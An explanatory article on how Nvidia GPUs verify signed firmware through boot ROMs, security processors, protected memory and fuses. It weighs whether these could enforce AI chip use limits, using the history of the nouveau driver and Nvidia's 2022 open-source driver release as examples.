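# Nvidia's signed firmware and GPU security processors as a means of enforcing limits on use

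## How an Nvidia GPU decides which code may run on it

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia built its first GPUs to draw images, and its current data-center GPUs are used to train and run large AI systems. A modern Nvidia GPU also contains small control processors that start the chip, manage its power and protect its memory. The most privileged code on these processors must carry a cryptographic signature from Nvidia, so owners cannot replace it with their own. Nvidia therefore still decides what code controls a chip after selling it.

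Governments and researchers are interested in using this arrangement to enforce use limits, meaning rules about what a chip may do, where, for whom or for how long. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, has asked for technical mechanisms to support them. Petrie (2024) worked out one such mechanism in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, a firmware update that would stop a chip from working without a current license from a regulator. Other proposals would have chips report their location or let the parties to an AI treaty check on each other. Whether the arrangement could support these proposals, by reporting on AI computing or refusing to run it, depends on how the chip starts up and what its control processors can detect.

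### The parts

An AI program starts on an ordinary computer, the host. It passes its heavy arithmetic to the driver, Nvidia's software on the host's central processor (CPU), and the driver sends the work to the GPU. The GPU's compute cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, carry it out. The machine's owner has complete control of the host, including the driver, and Nvidia has published the source code of the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system.

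The control processors are separate from the compute cores. For about ten years they used Nvidia's own Falcon design, short for "fast logic controller". Nvidia estimates that it shipped around 3 billion of them, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025). Nvidia then began to replace Falcon with cores based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, starting in 2016 according to RISC-V International and in 2015 according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024*. A chip now has 10 to 40 of these cores. Many do narrow jobs, such as running the display or the video decoder. The ones that matter for security are the PMU, which manages power, the security engine SEC2, and the GPU System Processor (GSP), which can reach everything in the GPU and turns the driver's general requests into detailed settings. Hopper, the generation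 of the H100, added a Foundation Security Processor (FSP) that makes the first checks at power-on.

Public knowledge of these processors is patchy. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found that Nvidia's published diagrams of the H100 named the FSP, GSP and SEC2 but left their functions largely unexplained, so they had to infer the division of labor from patents and intercepted traffic between the driver and the chip. The fullest account of the older design is the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, which covers Ampere and earlier generations. An Nvidia engineer wrote it, but Fernandes (2025) noted in *docs*, the patch that first proposed the text, that all the information came from public sources. The document explains the principles well but is a weaker guide to the details of any chip now on sale.

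The control processors run firmware, which the US standards agency NIST describes as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware. Some of this firmware is stored on the graphics card in a memory chip called the VBIOS. For one Ampere GPU, the Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* lists an image for the standard PC start-up procedure, another that puts a picture on the screen before the operating system loads, and two that hold Falcon code. After a reset, before the host loads any driver, code inside the GPU reads the VBIOS and uses it to start the PMU, SEC2 and GSP. The rest of the firmware is loaded later from files that Nvidia ships with the driver.

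The owner can change the firmware in both places. Anyone with the right tools can rewrite the memory chip on the card, and files on a disk are easy to edit. Gu and colleagues list rewriting the VBIOS and updating the firmware among the things an attacker of an H100 might do. The GPU therefore has to check each piece of firmware, wherever it came from.

### Why an owner cannot forge a signature

A digital signature makes that check possible. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes the general procedure, which uses a pair of keys. The signer makes signatures with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone may know the public key, which can only be used to check them.

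Applied to firmware, it goes like this:

1. Nvidia runs the finished firmware image through a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short number, the digest. Changing a single bit of the image gives a different digest.
2. Nvidia combines the digest with its private key. The result is the signature, and it travels with the image.
3. The chip, before running the image, computes the digest afresh.
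4. The chip then applies the public key to the signature and compares the outcome with its own digest. If the two match, the image is exactly what Nvidia signed. If they differ, the chip refuses to run the image or withholds privileges from it.

Ampere GPUs use RSA with 3,072-bit keys. The formulas here omit the padding that real systems add. Nvidia computes the signature *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, where *h* is the digest, *d* is the private key, and *n* is one of the two numbers in the public key. The chip uses the other number, *e*, to compute *s*^*e* mod *n*, which equals *h* if the signature is genuine. Finding *d* from *n* and *e* would require factoring *n* into its two primes, and the scheme's security depends on how hard that is for a number of this size.

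If an owner edits the firmware but keeps the old signature, the check fails at step 4 because the digests no longer match. Signing the edited firmware with their own private key also fails, because the chip checks the signature against Nvidia's public key. The owner's remaining option is to replace that public key with their own. To prevent this, designers store the key, or data used to verify it, where nobody can rewrite it. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual places as read-only memory, fuses and other memory that can be written only once.

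An attacker's remaining option is to obtain Nvidia's private key or the help of someone who can use it. Petrie considers both theft of the key and an employee who slips a back door into an official release. No check inside the chip would catch either, because the signature would be valid. A valid signature shows who approved the firmware, but the firmware may still contain mistakes.

### The root of trust

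Code that checks other code must itself be checked. In a GPU, this chain of checks starts with the boot ROM, a small program that is fixed into the silicon at the factory and cannot be changed afterwards. The boot ROM and the keys it relies on make up the root of trust. The boot ROM verifies the first piece of firmware, which verifies the second, and so on. This sequence is called secure boot.

Because the boot ROM is permanent, an owner cannot tamper with it, but Nvidia cannot repair it either, so a flaw there stays in every chip already made. MacDonald and colleagues give some idea of how often such code contains mistakes. They used AI agents to look for bugs in three open-source root-of-trust projects, and the maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs. The count covers changeable firmware and hardware designs as well as boot code, and it includes missing precautions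 as well as exploitable holes. None of the projects is Nvidia's. Still, anyone could inspect the source of these projects, while Nvidia's boot code is closed.

Attackers with physical access to the chip have other methods, such as disturbing the voltage at the right instant so that the processor skips an instruction or misreads a bit. OpenTitan, a root of trust that ships in Chromebooks, stores "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, so that one flipped bit cannot turn a failed check into a passed one.

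### Three levels of privilege

Firmware on a Falcon runs in one of three modes, and the mode determines which registers it may use. Registers are small storage cells whose contents set the hardware's behavior.

| Mode | Who checks the code | What the code may touch |
|---|---|---|
| Non-secure (level 0) | Nobody, according to the driver source | Only what needs no privileges |
| Light-secure (level 2) | Heavy-secure code that is already running | Some protected registers |
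| Heavy-secure (level 3) | The boot ROM, in hardware | Almost everything on the chip |

The sources disagree about non-secure mode. Comments in the Linux kernel driver define it as running unsigned code without privileges. According to the kernel's documentation page, non-secure code is typically signed too, and a heavy-secure Falcon has to load it. The driver's definition fits the history better. When Nvidia introduced the restrictions with its Maxwell generation, Ritger told the developers of nouveau, the community-built Linux driver, that only signed firmware would be able to use "certain aspects of the chip" (*NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, 2014). Ritger called the restricted set small and expected it to grow. Unsigned firmware could evidently still use the rest of the chip.

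The host can place a heavy-secure program in a Falcon's memory and request that the boot ROM start it, but the program gets heavy-secure privileges only after the boot ROM has verified its signature. On Ampere, the first such program is FWSEC, which comes from the VBIOS. It runs after every reset, verifies other firmware and loads it onto the remaining controllers, as the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* explains.

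A Falcon can enter light-secure mode only from heavy-secure mode, because heavy-secure software, not the boot ROM, verifies light-secure code. If the host could switch a Falcon into light-secure mode directly, the program would run unverified, and anyone in control of the host could give their program privileges that Nvidia reserves for its own code.

Nvidia's own software has to follow the rule too, which sometimes requires extra steps. On Ampere, the firmware that manages the GPU runs on the GSP in light-secure mode. While the GPU is running, SEC2 needs its own light-secure program. The host may not load it, and the GSP's firmware lacks the privilege to do so. The GSP therefore pauses its normal work and briefly runs a heavy-secure program that verifies and loads the code for SEC2, then resumes.

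### Protected memory and fuses

Checking code once does not help if someone can change it afterwards. The control processors have little memory of their own, and much of what they use is in the GPU's main memory, which other parts of the system can ordinarily write to.

To deal with this, heavy-secure code marks off a write-protected region of that memory. On Ampere, FWSEC creates one and puts power management data in it, after which only heavy-secure code can access the region. Courbot's *drm/nouveau/core*, the change that added secure boot to the nouveau driver, describes how such a region is used to load firmware. The host bundles the firmware for several Falcons into one file, together with the signatures. A heavy-secure Falcon copies the file into the write-protected region, verifies the signatures there, loads the firmware into the other Falcons and switches them to privileged mode.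 If the Falcon verified the file in ordinary memory before copying it, a hostile host could swap in different code between the two steps.

A write-protected region lasts only until the power goes off, so the GPU stores permanent data in fuses, tiny elements on the chip that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. On the H100, the fuses hold a secret key unique to each chip, which Nvidia burns in during manufacture. The GPU can use this key to produce an attestation, a signed report of its identity and the firmware it is running.

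Fuses can also be used to block outdated firmware. A signature has no expiry date, so an old release with a known hole remains validly signed, and an owner might install it on purpose. The standard remedy is to store on the chip the lowest firmware version it will accept, as a number that can only rise. Ampere appears to have a similar mechanism. FWSEC comes with several signatures, and the driver reads a fuse value to find the one that applies. The comments in the driver do not explain why, but the arrangement would let Nvidia retire an old release by raising the value.

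Nvidia is more explicit about the policy for newer chips than about the mechanism. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers using Secure AI mode on Hopper that they cannot downgrade from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. Petrie quotes an Nvidia product brief for the H100 that promises "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation".

### Controlling the firmware and controlling the work

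These checks apply only to firmware, not to the job that the user sends to the compute cores. A researcher's new training program needs no signature from Nvidia to run on the GPU, and neither does a weather forecast. Gu and colleagues found that this holds even in the H100's confidential computing mode, the most locked-down way to run the chip, where customers' AI programs work without modification. Some commands in that mode are signed, but with keys that the customer's own virtual machine and the GPU agree on. These signatures protect the customer's work from interference by the cloud provider and give Nvidia no control over what the customer runs.

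Signed firmware can therefore hold a use limit where the owner cannot edit it. To enforce the limit, the chip must also be able to detect the condition the rule covers and respond by refusing the work, slowing it down, or reporting it to someone who can act.

Petrie's design has all of these. The firmware observes use by counting clock cycles. The rule is a license, a small file signed with a regulator's own key that specifies one chip, a serial number and an allowance of cycles. When the allowance runs out, the firmware halts the chip until it receives another license. Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under six days at two billion cycles a second. To stop owners from using a license twice, the chip has to permanently record the license's serial number. Petrie suggests using spare fuses for this, but guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits are free.

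Most of the attacks Petrie then lists do not target Nvidia's signature. An owner might tamper with the wires that feed the cycle counter, find a way to use the chip that avoids the firmware's checks of the count against the allowance, or disable the halting mechanism.

To illustrate the division of labor, suppose a rule requires a certain GPU to run at half speed after January 1, 2030.

The rule could be stored in the GSP's firmware as a date and an instruction. Nvidia's signature would protect it, because if an owner changed the date, the signature would no longer match and the chip would not load the file. On Hopper and later chips, the date could instead be kept in a stored setting. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes such settings, called knobs, which change the chip's behavior without new firmware. A date kept there would be only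 as secure as the control over who may write to the setting.

The PMU would slow the chip. This part is fairly easy if the clock-speed registers are among those that unsigned code cannot access. Otherwise the owner could restore the original speed.

Giving the GPU a reliable date is difficult. It can count its own cycles, but only while it has power, and the count alone doesn't give the date. The driver could pass along the time from the host's clock, but the owner can set that clock to any year. A better source would be a time server that signs its answers. The GSP would send the server a random number, the server would return the number and the date under its signature, and SEC2, which already verifies data on the H100, would check the reply. Without the random number, an owner could record one answer in 2029 and replay it forever. The firmware would also have to handle the case where no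 answer comes. The only safe response is to slow the GPU down, which would penalize every honest owner with a broken connection.

The fuses would block a return to firmware from before the rule, but they would not make an owner install the new firmware. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for further purchases. An inspector could then use attestation to check which chips had the new version.

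A rule that halved the GPU's speed for anyone training an AI model above a certain size would use the signature, the fuses and the PMU as before, but would not need the time server. The firmware would, however, have to recognize a training run from inside the GPU, and the user could write the program in any way that disguised it. Petrie's design avoids this problem by counting all cycles, whatever they are used for, so Petrie expected it to be simpler to build than the cryptocurrency mining limiter that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to distinguish one kind of work from another.

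## Signed Falcon firmware and the nouveau driver, 2014 to 2023

Before the mining limiter, signed firmware had already kept some owners from getting the full speed of their cards. Starting with the GeForce GTX 900 series of September 2014, people who ran new Nvidia cards with the open-source nouveau driver got a fraction of the performance of Nvidia's own driver, largely because nouveau lacked signed firmware for one Falcon. Nvidia had made no rule about these users or about what they did with their cards.

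Nouveau began as a reverse-engineering project whose developers worked out how Nvidia's hardware behaves, then wrote their own driver and much of their own firmware. According to a post on the Phoronix forum, they had written code to switch the graphics engine from one program to another on chips through the first Maxwell generation. They had also written firmware for the PMU, the Falcon that manages power, and it could control the fans and raise the memory speed. They extracted Nvidia's firmware from its driver only for video decoding.

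### The announcement

On September 26, 2014, Ritger wrote to the nouveau developers about Maxwell's signature requirement. Ritger did not expect the requirement to be "the most popular decision", and offered to have Nvidia publish its firmware files separately from its driver, under terms that let nouveau pass them on to users. Nvidia would not promise compatibility between versions of the files, because its firmware engineers assumed that firmware and driver would always change together.

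Martin Peres replied to Ritger that the nouveau developers had wondered the day before which operations a Falcon would not perform without a signature.

Ritger's message linked to a short document with the answer, which a reader summarized in a comment under Slashdot's *NVIDIA Begins Requiring Signed GPU Firmware Images*. Unsigned firmware could no longer write to the card's flash memory or fuses, or interfere with its temperature sensors, all of which can ruin a card. Falcons that take commands from ordinary programs also lost access to physical memory and could use only virtual memory. A processor with physical access can read or write any address it can reach, including other programs' data, while virtual addresses pass through a table that the driver controls. The reader found the restrictions reasonable and argued that if Nvidia had meant harm, it would have required signed firmware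 for the card to work at all.

Ben Skeggs, nouveau's maintainer, called the change "inconvenient and frustrating" in a reply to Ritger. FECS and GPCCS, the two Falcons that switch between programs, had almost no access to anything outside the graphics engine, so Skeggs asked what would stop nouveau from continuing to run its own code on them. Skeggs also worried that Nvidia might give nouveau "crippled" firmware, with fewer functions than the version in its own driver.

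Ritger knew of no restriction on the graphics Falcons "off hand" and thought nouveau could keep using its own firmware until something specific prevented it. Ritger saw no benefit in releasing crippled firmware and thought Nvidia would do best to publish exactly the files it used itself, since it had already tested those.

Neither expectation held for long. A year later, Courbot and Peres told a developers' conference in *Status Report* (2015) that both FECS and the PMU needed signed firmware on second-generation Maxwell chips. The signing requirement now covered the code that nouveau needed to draw anything quickly.

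### Secure boot on second-generation Maxwell

Alexandre Courbot, an Nvidia engineer who worked on nouveau, wrote the code that lets the driver start these chips. A long comment in its source, which NVIDIA (2016) published with the code, sets out the whole procedure, including the use of the write-protected region described earlier:

1. The driver packs the firmware for each Falcon it wants to start, with Nvidia's signatures, into one block of data, or blob.
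2. The driver prepares a second blob containing a loader. Nvidia has signed this program too. Its name is ACR, for Access Controlled Regions.
3. The driver places the loader in the memory of a Falcon that is capable of heavy-secure mode, usually the PMU. It marks that memory as secure, writes the loader's signature into a register and starts the Falcon. The hardware checks the signature and, if it is valid, grants heavy-secure privileges.
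4. The loader seals off the first blob in the write-protected region.
5. The loader checks the signatures inside and switches each Falcon whose firmware passes to light-secure mode. By the end, no Falcon is left in heavy-secure mode.

In Courbot's shorter summary of the change, the loader copies the blob into the protected region at step 4. According to the longer comment, it does so only on Tegra, Nvidia's family of chips for mobile devices. On a graphics card, the loader leaves the blob where it is in video memory and sets the protected region around it.

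The driver code that starts this process is open source, but changing it does not let an owner run their own PMU firmware with privileges. The loader would reject that firmware at step 5, and a rewritten loader would fail at step 3. The host also cannot inspect the loader while it runs, because heavy-secure mode blocks outside reads and writes of the Falcon's internal state.

Unsigned code stays in non-secure mode, where it cannot reach what Nvidia's comment calls the "useful (but sensitive) registers".

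### Seventeen months without acceleration

Nvidia released two generations of Maxwell in the same year, and only the second required signed firmware. Courbot and Peres give the dates for both, so nouveau's progress on them can be compared. The first chip, GM107, came out in February 2014, and by March nouveau could use it for fast 2D and 3D graphics with firmware from Nvidia. Nouveau added fan control in October, and in April 2015 its developers replaced Nvidia's graphics firmware with their own.

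The GM204, released in September 2014, needed signed firmware. By December nouveau could display a picture with it, with the CPU doing the drawing. In September 2015 Courbot and Peres described further work as "stalled" until Nvidia released the firmware.

Part of the delay was organizational. Nvidia had always shipped firmware inside its own driver, so an engineer could change both at once. The Linux kernel has to keep old versions working with new firmware and new versions working with old firmware, so Nvidia had to settle on a format and a release policy, which it had never needed before. Courbot posted a first version of the loading code in October 2015 (Courbot 2015, *core*). The firmware followed on February 15, 2016, with an apology for the delay (Courbot 2016, *GM200/GM204 signed firmware for Nouveau*), about 17 months after the GTX 900 cards went on sale.

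Little besides the missing firmware had kept nouveau from running 3D games on the GM200. Less than 24 hours after the firmware files appeared, Skeggs had the shooter game Xonotic running on a GM200 card, according to Phoronix's *Nouveau Developers Already Got 3D Games Running On Maxwell GPUs*.

Nouveau had to wait for signed firmware again with each new generation. For Pascal, the next generation, Nvidia published files for the GP100 data-center chip in 2016, which Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source* described as a surprise. Support for consumer cards entered the driver only on March 7, 2017, through *drm/nouveau/gp10x* (Courbot, 2017), about a year after launch by the developers' reckoning. Turing came out in 2018, and nouveau gained graphics support for it in Linux 5.6, in 2020. Airlie's merge note for that release still listed the smaller Turing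 chips as unavailable because their firmware was not ready.

### Held at boot speed

The February 2016 firmware made 3D graphics possible with nouveau, but the cards still ran slowly. A graphics card starts at low clock speeds, and software raises them when there is work to do, which developers call reclocking. The PMU handles reclocking and runs the fans. Nouveau's own PMU firmware could no longer access the registers needed for either task, and Nvidia had not supplied a signed replacement.

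The loader was a second obstacle. Courbot explained that Nvidia had built a special version for nouveau that would load only graphics firmware, so even a signed PMU file would have been useless without a new loader. This was close to what Skeggs had feared in 2014, although Courbot presented it as temporary. Nvidia wanted nouveau to eventually use the same firmware as its own driver, but the main difficulty was again that Nvidia changed its firmware and driver together.

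The temporary arrangement lasted for years. Nouveau's *Status update* (2017) still listed the power-management firmware as missing, along with the fan control and reclocking that depended on it. Phoronix's *The NVIDIA vs. Open-Source Nouveau Linux Driver Benchmarks For Summer 2018* (2018) reported no sign that Nvidia would release the firmware. Slides from a 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference talk summarize the signed-firmware years with the line "No reclocking PMU firmware".

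A set of tests from December 2019 puts numbers on the loss. *Nouveau 2019 vs. NVIDIA Linux Performance* (2019) compared the two drivers in ten games on the same computer, using three cards. The GTX 680, from the Kepler generation of 2012, predates signed firmware, so nouveau can raise its clocks. The GTX 980 (second-generation Maxwell, 2014) and the GTX 1080 (Pascal, 2016) are both subject to the signature check. Five of the games, in frames per second:

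| Game | GTX 680, nouveau | GTX 680, Nvidia | GTX 980, nouveau | GTX 980, Nvidia | GTX 1080, nouveau | GTX 1080, Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomb Raider | 56 | 87 | 13 | 132 | 16 | 196 |
| Portal | 360 | 513 | 85 | 761 | 91 | 1,214 |
| DiRT Rally | 46 | 89 | 21 | 147 | 25 | 182 |
| Metro: Last Light Redux | 29 | 135 | 10 | 225 | 12 | 223 |
| Counter-Strike: Global Offensive | 19 | 180 | 19 | 271 | 19 | 301 |

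The newer cards beat the GTX 680 in all five games under Nvidia's driver, but under nouveau the order reversed in four of them. With nouveau, the GTX 680 ran Tomb Raider more than four times as fast as the GTX 980.

The missing firmware accounts for only part of the gap between the drivers. Nouveau was also slower than Nvidia's driver on the GTX 680, which doesn't require signed firmware. In Counter-Strike, nouveau reached the same frame rate on all three cards, so something other than the GPU's clock speed must have limited it.

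On the GTX 680, nouveau ran DiRT Rally at 52 percent of the speed of Nvidia's driver and Tomb Raider at 64 percent. At the same percentages, the GTX 980 would have reached about 77 frames per second in DiRT Rally and 84 in Tomb Raider, but with nouveau it reached only 21 and 13. By this rough estimate, the missing firmware slowed the GTX 980 by a factor of 3.6 in DiRT Rally and 6.5 in Tomb Raider, assuming that the developers had tuned nouveau equally well for both generations.

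In summer 2018, Phoronix also found that older cards running at their highest clock speeds were several times faster under nouveau than the GTX 980 Ti and GTX 1080 Ti, which were stuck at their boot clocks. One of the older cards, the GTX 780 Ti, reached over 70 percent of its speed under Nvidia's driver in Portal.

### Why sign the firmware at all?

Ritger's message announced the change without giving a reason. The usual explanation is that Nvidia wanted to prevent counterfeiting. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* reports that around 2010 the market was full of cards that fraudsters had loaded with the wrong firmware.

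The fraud relied on how manufacturers sort their chips. Some chips leave the factory with faulty parts or cannot run at the intended speed. The manufacturer switches off the bad parts, sets a lower speed and sells the chip as a cheaper model. Readers on Slashdot described how a seller could buy such a card for $80, load firmware that turned the disabled parts back on or reported a better model, and resell it for $200. In one case they cited, GT 440 cards reported their model as the GTX 660. The buyer got a card that was slow or kept crashing, and was likely to blame Nvidia.

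Some readers were unconvinced. One suggested that Nvidia could publish the test results for each serial number so that buyers could check what they had. Others suspected that many of the disabled parts worked properly and that the lock mainly protected the price difference between models. HotHardware credits the signatures with making the "overwhelming majority" of fake cards disappear, but gives no figures.

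Preventing counterfeiting is a good reason to protect the VBIOS and the fuses, which keep their contents when the power is off. It explains much less of what happened to nouveau, because the firmware that nouveau loads is lost when the computer shuts down and would be of little use to someone trying to pass off one card as another.

Security explains more of the signing requirement. Zhu and colleagues (2017) showed that altered firmware on one of the GPU's auxiliary processors could read and write the host computer's memory.

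The nouveau developers accepted that the host needed protection but thought Nvidia had gone too far. One of them had looked for a way to run the graphics Falcons without signed firmware, and concluded that the restrictions "go beyond what'd be necessary to protect the host from malicious firmware". Softpedia's *Nvidia in Hot Linux Water Again as It Blocks Access for Nouveau* reported the complaint. The argument is that bad code on a Falcon cannot harm the host if the Falcon cannot reach physical memory, so requiring a signature as well adds little. A cautious designer could answer that a single barrier may fail, and Zhu and colleagues did find ways around the IOMMU, the hardware meant to keep devices out of memory that does not belong to them. This risk is a reason to require signatures as a second layer for the graphics Falcons, but a weak reason to leave nouveau without signed PMU firmware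 for years, since a signed file from Nvidia would have posed no such danger.

Signing also changed whom nouveau's users had to trust. A Kepler card needs no closed firmware to start, so its owner can run only code that anyone can inspect. From the GTX 900 on, 3D graphics required Nvidia firmware that outsiders could not read. One Slashdot reader objected that this firmware might contain hidden functions, including surveillance.

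By 2017 the developers were complaining more about Nvidia than about the design. In their status update, they described communication with Nvidia as "mostly down". Courbot, their main contact, had left the company. Their most important requests went unanswered until weeks later, when more complete code than they had asked for appeared in nvgpu, a separate open-source driver that Nvidia preferred to develop itself.

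### A speed limit without a rule

The GTX 900 started at low speed, and unsigned code could not use the registers that raised it. Nvidia did not publish a signed program that would open those registers for nouveau. Withholding that program, and a loader that would accept it, was enough to cut performance by a large factor for years. The firmware contained nothing to detect nouveau or slow it down, and the chip did not need to identify the user, the program or the country it was in.

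The half-speed rule imagined earlier works only if unsigned code cannot restore the clock speed, and on these cards it could not. This arrangement also has an advantage over Petrie's license, because an owner who disabled Petrie's halting mechanism would have a working chip, while one who removes the PMU firmware from a GTX 980 has a slow one. Firmware that raised the clock speed only after checking a license would have the same advantage, but it would still need a reliable way to check the license.

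The limit also affected the wrong people, those who had chosen an open-source driver. For the first 17 months they had no 3D graphics at all, partly because Nvidia had no process for publishing firmware. If a government made a chip's speed depend on signed files, honest owners would risk similar delays whenever the issuer was slow, changed its format or lost the one engineer who handled requests.

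The nouveau case was a fairly mild test of the signature scheme's strength. Ritger had predicted that the nouveau developers would find any holes in the scheme, and they were certainly skilled enough to look. But anyone who needed full speed could install Nvidia's driver, so few people had much to gain from breaking the scheme. The developers also wanted a driver that Linux distributions could ship, so they couldn't rely on a leaked key. A company with thousands of smuggled AI chips would have no free alternative and would be willing to use a leaked key.

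Other hobbyists had more reason to try to get around the signatures, which had also stopped overclockers from modifying their cards' firmware. In 2023 some of them defeated part of the VBIOS lock, so that owners could install firmware meant for other cards. However, a commenter on OSNews pointed out that the chip's own signature check at start-up still worked.

Nouveau's speed problem eased only when Nvidia supplied different firmware, which lets the driver hand the work to the GSP on Turing and later cards. In a talk reported by LWN, Airlie called this a big improvement on the firmware Nvidia had made for nouveau alone. The GTX 900 and 1000 cards have no GSP that can run the new firmware.

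## The GPU System Processor and the 2022 open-source driver release

The GSP, which finally let nouveau run newer cards at their full clock speeds, grew out of Nvidia's plan to replace Falcon. NVIDIA (2016) explained the plan in slides for a July RISC-V workshop. More than 15 kinds of hardware engine used a Falcon by then, but it was slow, had no data cache, could not run a full operating system and could address little memory. Its addresses were 24 or 32 bits long, according to the slides, and a 24-bit address covers 16 MB, less than half the size of the firmware that Nvidia later wrote for the GSP.

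Nvidia wanted a core with more than twice Falcon's performance, 64-bit addresses and an area under 0.1 square millimeters. Of the six designs it compared, only ARM's A53 and the RISC-V core Rocket offered 64-bit addresses, and the A53 was too large. Nvidia decided to build its own RISC-V core and put it next to a Falcon inside the same engine, which would keep security code separate from everything else. Ampere GPUs still use this pairing. Their GSP first runs FWSEC, a Falcon program, and later GSP-RM, a RISC-V program.

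The first GPUs with a GSP were the Turing cards of 2018, according to Tom's Hardware, but Nvidia's drivers took years to make much use of it. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Unlocks GPU System Processor (GSP) for Improved System Performance* (January 2022) reported that driver version 510 could give the GSP work that the host's CPU had always done. Only a few products, mostly for data centers, used the GSP this way by default. In May 2022, Nvidia described a phased rollout "over the past year", so the first use may date from 2021.

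Nvidia's stated reason was performance. The *GSP Firmware* chapter of its driver manual explains that a processor on the chip can reach the hardware's internals with less delay than the host's CPU can.

### One driver in two halves

The core of Nvidia's driver is the Resource Manager, or RM. When the GSP is in use, RM runs as two programs, CPU-RM on the host and GSP-RM on the chip. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reproduced a note in which Nvidia described this split to Linux developers.

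The halves exchange messages through two queues. The host puts requests in the command queue, and GSP-RM puts results in the status queue. Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* describes the format. Each message starts with a header for managing the queue, followed by a second header with the number of the function to run, and then the parameters. A message can fill at most 16 memory pages, or 64 KB at the usual page size. The driver splits longer requests into pieces and uses a special function number to mark every piece after the first as a continuation. Depending on the request, the driver either waits for the reply or continues immediately.

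Many of the driver's requests to GSP-RM are either `rm_alloc`, to create an object, or `rm_control`, to perform an operation on one.

To raise the clock speed on a Kepler card, nouveau changed the registers itself. With GSP-RM, the driver sends a function number and parameters, and GSP-RM works out the register settings and applies them. If GSP-RM returned an error, the driver could not write to the registers itself, because Nvidia had blocked unsigned code from writing to the registers that raise the clock, starting with the second generation of Maxwell.

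### Starting an Ampere GPU

The host supplies GSP-RM from an ordinary file each time the driver starts, so the chip has to verify it and keep it in protected memory. On Ampere this takes two other signed programs:

1. At power-on, the GPU runs FWSEC, which starts the other control processors and also clears the video memory. On consumer cards it clears part of the memory at first and the rest in the background, and the driver has to wait before using the remainder.
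2. The driver finds FWSEC in the VBIOS, writes a command called FRTS into its input buffer, and runs it again on the GSP in heavy-secure mode. As the Linux kernel documentation describes, this command creates the write-protected region, named WPR2.
3. The driver loads a program called Booter onto SEC2 and passes it the location of GSP-RM in memory.
4. Booter moves GSP-RM into the protected region, checks its signature and starts the GSP's RISC-V core.
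5. GSP-RM finishes setting up the GPU and begins to process the command queue.

As with the loader on Maxwell, the driver starts these programs but cannot do their work itself. An edited Booter would fail at step 3, and an edited GSP-RM would fail at step 4. Nvidia publishes Booter in the same repository as its open-source driver, but only as a binary.

Shutting down also requires signed code. Courbot (2026) explained in *gpu*, a message to other kernel developers, that Nova, a new open-source driver, left the GSP running and WPR2 in place when the host detached it. Nova could not start again because it has to set up WPR2, and the old region blocked this. Only resetting the GPU by hand fixed the problem. Larabel (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's Nova Driver Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2* that a fix went into the code for Linux 7.2. Nova now notifies GSP-RM that it is detaching, then runs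 Booter Unloader, a signed counterpart of Booter, and runs FWSEC again.

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start GSP-RM through the FSP instead of SEC2.

### Did Nvidia open its driver or move it?

In May 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the parts of the driver that run inside the operating system, with driver version 515. The license lets anyone change and redistribute the code. Nvidia considered it ready for production on Turing and Ampere data-center GPUs but only alpha quality on consumer and workstation cards. CUDA, the software that AI programs use to run calculations on the GPU, stayed closed-source.

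Hector Martin, a developer of Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple's computers, was unimpressed by the open driver. Nvidia had "moved most of it to firmware" and left the driver to send requests there, Martin wrote in a May 12 post quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware*. Martin counted almost 900 functions in 34 MB of firmware and thought patents and licensing agreements might have prevented Nvidia from publishing more.

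File sizes seem to support this. The blog threedots.ovh measured the main binary of the closed kernel driver at 44 MB and its open counterpart at 6.3 MB. The GSP firmware released with them was 39 MB, somewhat more than Martin's figure. Together, the open driver and the firmware come to about 45 MB, almost the same size as the closed driver.

That match is probably a coincidence. The closed driver also supports GPUs from before Turing, contains the firmware for the Falcons, and can run newer cards without the GSP, so some of its 44 MB has no equivalent in either half. The GSP file is also mostly data. The blog lists about 9.7 MB of executable code for RM and 29 MB of data. If that code held only 900 functions, they would average more than 10 KB each, which is long for a single routine. Martin may have counted the requests that the host can make, which many smaller routines carry out.

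Better support for the charge comes from Dave Airlie of Red Hat, who maintains Linux's graphics subsystem and welcomed the new firmware. In *nouveau*, a September 2022 talk on the state of the drivers, he said that Nvidia had moved its "secrets" to the GSP, which allowed it to release the rest. He said that most of the proprietary functionality was now on the GSP.

Martin was right about where the code went, but that does not show that Nvidia moved it there to look open. Nvidia had chosen RISC-V six years before the release and had been selling chips with a GSP for four years. Its closed driver also uses the same firmware, which would be pointless if the GSP existed only to hide code from readers of the open driver.

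Cloud computing gave Nvidia another reason to move GPU management off the host. In a 2024 talk summarized by RISC-V International, an Nvidia vice president described how several virtual machines can share one GPU. A small program on the GSP, called the separation kernel, gives each virtual GPU its own partition and keeps the partitions from interfering with each other. In confidential computing, the customer has the GPU to themselves and the cloud provider's software cannot influence it. This would be hard to arrange if the GPU's management code ran on a host that the provider controlled.

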